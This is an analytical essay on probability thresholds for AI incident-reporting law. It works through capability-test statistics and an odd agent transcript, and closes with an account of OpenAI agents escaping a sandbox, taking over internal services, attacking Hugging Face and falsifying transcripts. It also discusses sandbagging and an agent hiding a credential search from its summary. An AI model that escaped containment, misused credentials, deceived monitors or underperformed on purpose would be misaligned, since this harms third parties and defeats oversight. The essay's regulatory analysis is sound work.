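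Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a standard lawyers know how to argue about. This standard makes sense when wrongly ruling for either side is about equally bad. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* shows how to work out from a threshold how bad each kind of error is taken to be relative to the other. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20%, but not if it were lower, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a 50% threshold for AI reports treats a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm, which is hard to defend when the danger is a stolen model or a weapon.

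A court can test New York's current standard, "reasonable belief", against what the developer's engineers knew at the time. Its weakness is that it may amount to "more likely than not". The US Supreme Court has used a similar phrase in criminal law, describing probable cause as a reasonable ground for belief in guilt. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) asked 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to express six legal standards as percentages. The law treats probable cause as a lower standard than "more likely than not", but the judges put the two close together, at 49.7% and 54.4% on average. If courts read New York's phrase the same way, a developer could lawfully keep quiet about a signal with a 40% chance of being real.

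The EU's Code of Practice uses "reasonably suspect", which should allow earlier reports, and American drug-trial rules use "reasonable possibility". Such phrases let a developer use its experience and consider details that no drafter could list, but they fail if readers take them to mean different probabilities.

Lawmakers could instead require a report whenever the developer "cannot rule out" the danger. This prevents a company from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, but taken literally, it covers almost everything. Suppose a developer has 10,000 signals, 10 of which reflect real dangers, with the same costs as before. Reporting all of them saves $200 million and wastes about $2 billion. Reporting only those with the detail from the Bayes example catches 5 of the 10 dangers, saves $100 million and wastes about $20 million. The 2025 proposal to report any event that weakens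 a developer's written safety claims has a similar problem, because evidence can weaken a claim that remains almost certainly true.

A very low threshold can work when reports impose little burden. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event". An entry there is far less burdensome than a legal filing, so the expected-cost rule also gives a much lower threshold.

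Another approach is to presume the danger is real once a specified event occurs, unless the developer shows otherwise, as American health-privacy law does for data breaches. This gives the developer a reason to keep good records, since it can't rebut the presumption without them. The law must still specify how low the probability of danger has to be to rebut the presumption. A developer with poor records may also have to report many harmless events.

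Fixed event triggers don't use probabilities. Gomez and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. A health ministry doesn't have to estimate the chance of an epidemic, because the drafters considered that when they chose the diseases. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control. EU financial regulation uses more measurable triggers, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

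Lists miss whatever their drafters left out. Gomez and colleagues tried their own framework, which combines the list with seven other criteria, on ten incidents. Using it, they discarded an alleged plot involving the poison ricin and a case where someone had failed to pass on a credible warning. Some listed events are also hard to confirm. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but a developer may be unable to confirm that anyone copied its weights, which is another reason to use unauthorized access as the trigger.

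Finally, the threshold could fall as severity rises, as it does under the expected-cost rule. A law might require a report at a 10% probability for dangers to a few people and at 1% for dangers to hundreds. Current laws vary the deadline with severity, but not the required certainty. Under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, for example, the deadlines are 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

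A sliding threshold lets the developer dispute the severity as well as the probability, and both are uncertain. It can also produce absurd results in extreme cases. If a report could save $2 trillion, the formula would require one at a probability of about one in ten million, and almost any anomaly might qualify. A few broad severity bands with a minimum probability would avoid that, but they would exclude some remote dangers.

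### How people read "reasonable suspicion"

American law requires doctors, teachers and others who work with children to report suspected abuse, and most states express the threshold in words such as "suspicion". For *Reasonable suspicion* (2005), Levi and Brown sent an anonymous survey in spring 2004 to all 2,051 members of the Pennsylvania chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and 1,249 completed it. The paediatricians imagined that they had examined an injured child and learned as much as they could, then stated in two ways how likely abuse had to be before they had reasonable suspicion.

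On a scale from 0% to 100%, their answers were spread widely:

| Probability of abuse needed for "reasonable suspicion" | Share of paediatricians |
|---|---|
| 10% to 35% | 35% |
| 40% to 50% | 25% |
| 60% to 70% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 15% |

The other question was how high abuse had to rank on a list of possible explanations for the injury. About 12% of the paediatricians said first or second, 41% said third or fourth, and 47% said fifth or lower was enough. Of the respondents, 85% gave contradictory answers to the two questions. Many wanted a probability of 50% to 60% but also said that abuse could rank fourth or fifth, even though an explanation with more than half of the probability must rank first. Residents answered much as more experienced doctors did.

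Later surveys found much the same. *Mandated reporting thresholds for community professionals* (2012) found that 83% of 1,233 people in other occupations with a duty to report gave inconsistent answers. *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting* (Levi and Whitehead, 2008) found that specialists did no better, with thresholds ranging from 10% to 100% among 81 members of an honour society for clinicians and researchers in the field. In *How Childcare Providers Interpret ‘Reasonable Suspicion’ of Child Abuse* (2015), 21% of 355 childcare workers wanted a probability of at least 83% before reporting, while 12% chose one between 1% and 32%.

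*Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) put the same questions to German paediatricians, using a German legal phrase that means roughly "weighty evidence". Germany encourages reports of abuse but doesn't require them. Of the 1,581 respondents, 78% set the threshold at 50% or higher, and opinions varied more within each country than between the two. The response rate was only 9% and the surveys were 15 years apart, so the comparison between countries is weak, but these problems cast less doubt on the disagreement within each country.

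Even judges disagree about the probability that "reasonable suspicion" requires. In the survey of judges, the average answer was 42.1%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for "more likely than not". Judges also have a reason to set the threshold higher than an AI regulator would, because they apply the phrase to police stops, where a lower threshold means that officers stop more innocent people.

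These people were responding to imagined cases, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers and can ask the regulator what a phrase means. With so few companies to supervise, a regulator could probably get them to interpret the phrase more consistently than thousands of doctors do. The high probability people require before reporting is a bigger problem than their disagreement about it. Every band in Levi and Brown's results starts at 10% or higher, so hardly any of those paediatricians would have reported a signal with a 4.8% chance of being real. A legislature that wants reports at a 1% probability is unlikely to get them by setting the threshold at "reasonable suspicion".

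In Relias Media's *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases*, Levi says that a ballpark number would improve agreement but not make it perfect. Mock trials described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* support this, because changing a stated percentage affected verdicts while changing the verbal definition of the burden of proof did not. The paper also recounts research on the UN's climate panel, which reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Members of the public took the phrase to mean 65% to 75%, and the researchers found that words and numbers together communicated risk most accurately. An AI law could keep a familiar phrase and print a percentage next to it.

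### Rare catastrophes and missing numbers

Many lawyers distrust such percentages. The US Supreme Court has said that probable cause is incapable of "quantification into percentages" because it deals with probabilities. Kerr (2011) replies that this is exactly why someone might quantify it. Goldberg's *Getting Beyond Intuition* (2013) accepts that a number can create a false sense of precision in complex cases, but argues that in some cases a vague standard has almost no advantages. A number seems suitable for a capability test with a known error rate, but not for a single strange transcript.

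The objection is stronger for catastrophes that have never happened, because they have no base rate. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger space shuttle disaster, criticized NASA for turning engineers' subjective judgments into numbers while ignoring historical data, which produced risk estimates that were far too low. An AI developer that wanted to avoid reporting could likewise produce an estimate of 0.5%, and an official would struggle to prove it wrong.

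However, the decision often doesn't require a precise probability. Suppose officials can say only that a false alarm costs between $50,000 and $1 million, and that a report on a real danger saves between $10 million and $1 billion. The highest C and lowest B give a threshold of 9.1%, while the lowest C and highest B give 0.005%. If engineers think the chance of a theft is between 10% and 40%, they should report, whatever the true values of C and B are within those ranges. *Cost Curves* (2006), a paper on comparing classification programs, quotes a similar point, that it can be enough to know which side of a critical value the costs fall on.

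If the engineers' range is 2% to 20%, it overlaps with the range of thresholds, and the bounds no longer settle the question. Lawmakers then have to decide how many times worse one error is than the other, which is a more familiar kind of decision than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Courts have long endorsed a ratio of this kind. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) observe that judges avoid defining "reasonable doubt" but readily quote William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10 / 11, or 91%. The judges in the 2016 survey put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 90.1% on average. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that people can agree on a ratio without first agreeing on a probability. For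 AI, lawmakers could decide how many false alarms they would accept for one real warning. If they would accept 99, the threshold is 1%.

The lower bound on B depends on how often an early report would prevent an AI catastrophe, and there is still no good evidence about that. If nobody in the office that receives reports can understand or act on them, B may be close to zero, and even a probable danger may not justify the burden of filing.

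People also can't reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance when judging a single odd event under a deadline. A law that only required reports above 1% would therefore lead to arguments about numbers that nobody can check. Lawmakers would do better to use the formula while drafting, with rough ranges for each kind of signal, and list as reportable the observable events for which the probability is clearly above the threshold. Developers would then need to estimate probabilities only for signals that the list doesn't cover.

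## Judging a partly successful capability test

In Example A, a model completed 3 of 10 runs of a dangerous task, and its developer had set the danger threshold at a 50% success rate. Ten runs are too few to show that the model is below the threshold, and the test itself may understate or overstate the model's ability.

### What three successes in ten establish

The model's true success rate is the share of runs it would complete if the developer ran the task many thousands of times. The exact 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 6.7% to 65.2%, which includes the 50% threshold. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of ten-run tests, and one with a true rate of 65.2% would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5%. A model with a true rate of 50%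 would succeed three or fewer times in about 17% of such tests.

More runs narrow the range. The table assumes that 30% of them keep succeeding.

| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Excludes 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% | No |
| 20 | 6 | 12% to 54% | No |
| 30 | 9 | 15% to 49% | Barely |
| 50 | 15 | 18% to 45% | Yes |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 40% | Yes |

Thirty runs might not be enough, because the share of successes will vary from test to test. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a 30-run test has a 59% chance of ruling out a rate of 50%, and a 100-run test has a 98% chance, so the developer should plan for about 100 runs. If 45% of the runs succeeded, ruling out 50% would take just over 400 runs, but the result would hardly matter, since a model that succeeds 45% of the time is about as dangerous as one that succeeds 50% of the time.

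The improvement over the previous model is also uncertain. That model succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%. If the two models were equally able and had three successes between them, the new model would get all three about 10% of the time.

A confidence interval does not give the probability that the model is above the threshold. To calculate that, the developer needs a starting estimate. If it considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test, then after 3 successes in 10 the probability that the true rate is above 50% is 11%. If it instead assumed that the new model was no better than the old one, and pooled their results as 3 successes in 20, the probability would be below 0.1%. A sensible starting estimate would give a probability between these two, and the 1% reporting threshold, based on the costs assumed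 earlier, also falls between them. Since the starting estimate can determine whether a report is required, the engineers should write theirs down so that someone else can check it.

The 50% threshold also needs to specify how many attempts an attacker gets. At a 30% success rate, two independent attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success. Even at 6.7%, the bottom of the interval, ten attempts give about 50%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a failed one may alert the defenders, but the number of attempts still affects the chance of success.

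### Why a score may understate ability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools and more computation. In a review of its first year of testing under its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in writing before it answers. The company thought the tests were unlikely to have understated the models' abilities by much. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. If the testers in Example A used a weak setup, the estimate of the model's ability should go up.

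Refusals also lower the measured success rate. Suppose the model declined to try in four of the seven failed runs. Its success rate in the runs it attempted would then be three out of six, or 50%, with an interval from 12% to 88%. A thief who copied the weights could train the refusals away, so the 50% figure is the relevant one for theft. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the EU's Code of Practice addresses this by calling for evaluators to have, where appropriate, versions of the model with minimal safeguards.

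A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes. Extra runs don't help, because a model can hold back in all of them. Testers can look for an odd pattern, such as a model that fails a dangerous task but does well on harmless tasks that need the same skills. Without such a pattern, the possibility of sandbagging should raise the estimate a little, but nobody can say exactly how much.

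Tests can also become too easy to measure further improvement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that document, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models had reached the top of the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Example A's test still has room to register improvement, but its successor may not.

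### Why a score may overstate danger

The developer should first check whether the model took a shortcut or recalled the answer from its training data. If two of the three successes came from a shortcut and the developer counts them as failures, the result is 1 success in 10 and the interval runs from 0.3% to 45%, which excludes the threshold. So reading three transcripts can change the conclusion as much as dozens of extra runs. But the model might have succeeded in those two runs even if no shortcut had been available. If the developer drops them instead, the result is 1 success in 8 and the interval reaches 53%, which no longer excludes the threshold.

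The task may also be easier than a real attack, for example if nobody is defending the network. This makes the success rate less likely to reflect a real danger. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 25% chance that the model would succeed more than 50% of the time with good elicitation, and a 20% chance that such a model could also beat a defended target. The probability of a real danger is then 25% × 20%, or 5%.

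Finally, a report prevents less harm if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a model already on the market. Testers can measure how much the model adds by running an uplift trial, in which one group works with the model and a control group works without it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did when they were unsure

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model weights, although it had not decided that the model needed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes part of the evidence, a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte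 graded the plans. Anthropic's system card reported average scores of 25% without the model and 63% with Opus 4, about 2.5 times as high.

With groups that small, a few unusually skilled people could change the result considerably. A plan that scores 2.5 times as high is not 2.5 times as likely to produce a weapon. Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI asked at the time whether the biology tests used by AI companies measure the real risk at all.

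Anthropic didn't have to settle these questions, because the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed ordinary safeguards only if the company could show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the key tests, so Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for stronger safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the stronger safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

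In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use software, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered stronger safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the classification a precaution.

Both companies acted on evidence that would have failed a "more likely than not" standard, or at least evidence that neither was willing to say met it. But they were deciding about their own products and could reverse the decision without asking anyone.

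Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, no longer ties each threshold to a safety level. It instead calls for strong arguments that the risk is low, while keeping the ASL-3 protections for ordinary chemical and biological risks. The company explains that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

The policy is more specific about AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. Doubt about whether the rate has doubled is not enough by itself, as it was under the 2025 rule.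 But a forecast that it will double can be enough, and the role of automation need only be plausible.

### The November 2026 threshold decision

Anthropic applied this rule to a case much like Example A, with an estimate close to a threshold and a wide margin of error. In its August risk report, which covered models up to July 15, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version and found it less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than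 "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. So METR's complaint was mainly about how the public report described the uncertainty. The report said "less than two", which did not tell readers that the company's own estimate was very close to the threshold.

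METR then assessed the pace in October, using a composite of many benchmark scores. Brinsa reports that METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI. In an informal poll, Anthropic's employees thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which shows that personal impressions are a poor measure of a whole company's progress.

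On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model while the filing is about where the research is going.

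Waiting for observed evidence would have meant recognizing an acceleration late, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic disclosed in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. Forecasts avoid this delay but are harder for outsiders to check, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

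Even people with similar information disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the line. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded before the November 10 filing that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

### Crossing an internal threshold and owing a report

A developer that crosses its own threshold has to do what its policy requires. For AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings with outside review. California gives such policies some legal force. Kodama and Chen note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to comply with its own published framework.

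None of this requires the developer to tell the government, because current laws do not clearly make new capabilities reportable. Company and legal thresholds also measure different things. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy and handles statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. The November announcement went to investors because securities law requires a company going public to disclose its risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

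A confidential report could have given officials more information than the public received. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reason to withhold the information from competitors, but not from a government office that can protect it.

The expected-cost rule also suggests that a duty to report should start at a lower probability than a duty to add safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections involve more than 100 security controls and sometimes block legitimate questions, so applying them needlessly is a burden. Sending a test result to an agency should be much less of one. A report can still be useful once safeguards are in place, because safeguards can fail. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its misuse filters had had a gap for eleven months. A competitor may also be about to reach the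 same capability without safeguards.

### Should "cannot rule out" trigger a report?

The best argument for this trigger is that two leading developers used it in 2025 for decisions that were more expensive than a report. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can either pay for more runs to reduce the uncertainty or file the report. Kolt and colleagues would go further and have developers share their safety evaluation results with governments as a general practice, which would avoid arguments about whether a particular result crossed a line.

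The main difficulty is that doubt tends to persist. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of its AI research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Once a developer can't rule out a capability in one model, it probably can't rule it out in any stronger one. Officials might find the first report valuable, but by the tenth they would learn only that the test was still inconclusive.

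The trigger could also reward overconfidence. A careless developer can avoid reporting by declaring the danger excluded, even when a careful one would admit that it can't exclude the danger and would have to report. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges the related problem that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

A regulator could deal with much of this by defining what it takes to rule out a capability. For a repeatable test, the developer would have to show that the top of the 95% interval is below a stated success rate, after elicitation that meets a stated standard. In Example A the top is 65%, so the developer hasn't ruled out a 50% success rate. The regulator would need to choose the rate carefully, because six runs without a success are enough to rule out 50%, but ruling out 5% takes 72. The regulator could also limit the duty to the first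 time a developer can't rule out a given capability and any later time the evidence changes substantially, with routine updates for the models in between.

This would not work for a question like whether AI has doubled the pace of research, where the interval depends on which assumptions the analyst prefers. For such questions, a better rule would require the developer to report its central estimate and the range of plausible estimates whenever that range reaches the threshold. Anthropic would then have had to send the August estimate to the government, along with its uncertainty.

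### A procedure for Example A

At a 1% reporting threshold, three successes in ten may already justify a report, but a short delay to gather better evidence is still reasonable.

1. **Rerun the test.** The developer chooses the number of runs in advance, say 90 more, and counts all of them. If it could stop whenever the total looked reassuring, it would sometimes get a reassuring total by luck.

2. **Strengthen the elicitation.** Testers repeat the task with refusals removed, better tools, a larger computing budget and several attempts per run. They also read every successful transcript for shortcuts and every failed one for refusals. The EU's Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release, which is a reasonable guide to how long this takes.

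3. **Get a second reader.** Someone who didn't design the test and has no stake in the release should see the raw results and make an estimate before hearing the team's. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" and had relied on a sample too small to show much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. A second reader can therefore find that the conclusion is right and the argument for it is not.

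4. **Set a date for reporting an unresolved result.** The developer sets it on the day of the first result, no more than 20 business days ahead and before it gives anyone else access to the model. Suppose the stronger setup produces 48 successes in 100. The interval then runs from 38% to 58%, and hundreds more runs might not settle which side of 50% the model is on. On the chosen date, the developer sends the authority the counts, the interval, a description of the setup and any disagreement between the readers.

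## Judging an odd agent transcript

In Example B, an AI agent doing ordinary work for a developer's engineers searched for a credential that nobody had given it, then left the search out of its summary. To find out what the agent was doing, the developer needs the transcript and any other records of the same task. Repeating the task many times would show only how often agents behave this way.

### Questions to ask of Example B

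To check whether anyone instructed the agent to search for a key, a reviewer should read the engineer's request, the agent's standing instructions and the list of tools it could use. If these allowed the agent to find its own key, the search was ordinary work.

Instructions often have gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions in that incident barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but didn't forbid it to submit forms. Instructions can also account for only part of what an agent does. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 to escape from an isolated system and report back.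 The model did both, then found a route to the wider internet.

An outsider may also have given the instruction by hiding commands in a file or web page that the agent read. As Hoefer explains, the US agencies' voluntary guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The guidance excludes actions directed mainly by an attacker.

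Login and network records are better evidence than the transcript of whether the agent reached anything outside its task. If the agent found no credential, it has not reached anything yet. If it found one and used it on another company's system, the developer should act at once, even before understanding why the agent did so.

To judge whether an agent concealed its odd behavior, reviewers can check whether its summaries usually mention dead ends. The transcript itself may also be inaccurate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face break-in. Reviewers should compare a transcript with logs that the agent can't edit.

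The developer can check old transcripts for similar behaviour. If its agents have looked for missing keys in hundreds of tasks and never misused one, another such search is weak evidence of a problem. If the searches began with the newest model, they deserve more attention.

**Was this a test designed to elicit the behaviour?** Example B was ordinary work, not a test. The answer determines whether a test exemption can apply. It also affects the base rate, because people design such tests to make rare behaviour common.

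The developer could check the instructions and login records within hours. Searching for earlier cases may take days, and the question of concealment may never have a clear answer.

### The same transcript at different base rates

Anthropic has measured how often its models do something close to what the agent may have done in Example B. It placed them in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

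Suppose the developer in Example B reviews ordinary transcripts and finds that summaries omit a quarter of harmless dead ends. Suppose also that an agent that knew it was out of bounds would always omit the search. The omission is then four times as likely if the agent knew as if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 4.

The table applies that ratio to both models. The first two rows use the test results as base rates. The last two are based on the assumption that, in ordinary work, Mythos 5.2 knowingly goes out of bounds in 0.1% of comparable cases and Mythos 5 does so about 12.6 times as often, as it did in the test.

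| Model and setting | Base rate | Probability after seeing the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, weakened sandbox | 39% | 72% |
| Mythos 5.2, weakened sandbox | 3.1% | 11% |
| Mythos 5, ordinary work (assumed) | 1.26% | 4.9% |
| Mythos 5.2, ordinary work (assumed) | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The developer would report only the first case under a "more likely than not" standard, but the first three at the 1% threshold used earlier. In ordinary work, then, the same transcript would require a report if it came from Mythos 5 but not if it came from Mythos 5.2.

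These base rates are rough stand-ins. The developer needs to know what share of past credential searches were improper, and can learn that only by reviewing them.

How often a model misbehaves can depend heavily on its setting. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it during a hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A base rate from tests without them could therefore greatly overstate the danger in a customer's transcript, and a base rate from customer use could understate the danger in a test transcript.

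When a model suspects it is being tested, its transcript is harder to interpret, because good behaviour may show only how it acts when it thinks someone is watching. Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, so some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may not carry over to ordinary work.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in began with a series of odd transcripts. Most dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

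| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Agents in training runs tried to get around blocked access and began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service | OpenAI's account mentions nobody |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
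| June 26–27 | Agents in a hacking evaluation took administrator control of the internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable | Responders discovered the takeover on July 5, took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Evaluations resumed on July 7 |
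| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face from July 11 | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down |
| July 16–17 | The attack on Hugging Face was over | Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. It linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face on July 20, then told the public on July 21 |

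At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials for live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this took less than 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's training was partly responsible because it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

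Different people saw each early sign, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. The June alert may also have looked less serious because the test was an evaluation of hacking skill, which is supposed to produce hacking. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the break-in to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks.

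A report in late May could have named Hugging Face as a company to warn, if someone had checked where the agents were going when the team first saw them online. OpenAI's investigation later found that, on May 26, other agents had created content on Hugging Face using login tokens that its users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the attack announced in July.

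Investigators still disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents thought Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that had accidentally been made impossible. If people with more than a thousand transcripts can't agree on the motive, a reporting rule shouldn't depend on it. Whatever the agents' motive, it was clear by late May that they were on the internet without permission.

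### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

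OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' activity in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting choices out of worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in.

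Their report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did in July. But a reporting duty would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, and the public has had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of that.

### Whether the break-in met California's threshold

California's emergency office said at the August 10 hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED, the law did not apply because it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

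The first reason rules out three of SB 53's four reportable events. Nobody has reported an injury or damage near $1 billion from the break-in. But the fourth, deception by a model, does not require harm.

The second reason relies on too broad a reading of the test exemption. As Arnold and Llerena argued, OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

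The deception clause's condition about oversight is probably met too. The agents altered their transcripts because they believed an automated scorer would read them, so OpenAI could argue that they wanted a better score, not freedom from oversight. But transcripts are one of the main ways a developer monitors its agents, and a falsified transcript misleads a safety reviewer as well as a scorer.

The last condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the act does not specify the baseline for that increase. Before July, few people would have expected hundreds of agents to coordinate an attack on another company without human direction. Compared with those expectations, the incident showed a higher risk. OpenAI could answer that the damage was limited, that the main model was never going to be released, and that falsifying a few transcript entries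 did not make a billion-dollar disaster more likely.

The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but only because of this last condition. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days after the hearing, so unless OpenAI had already shared it, the office assessed the deception clause without the most relevant facts. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident didn't meet the deception clause.

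### Applying the test exemption

A regulator could decide what an evaluation was "designed to elicit" by reading the test plan the developer wrote beforehand. If the plan lists the behaviour, the exemption applies. Without a written plan, a developer could claim afterwards that it had been testing for whatever behaviour appeared.

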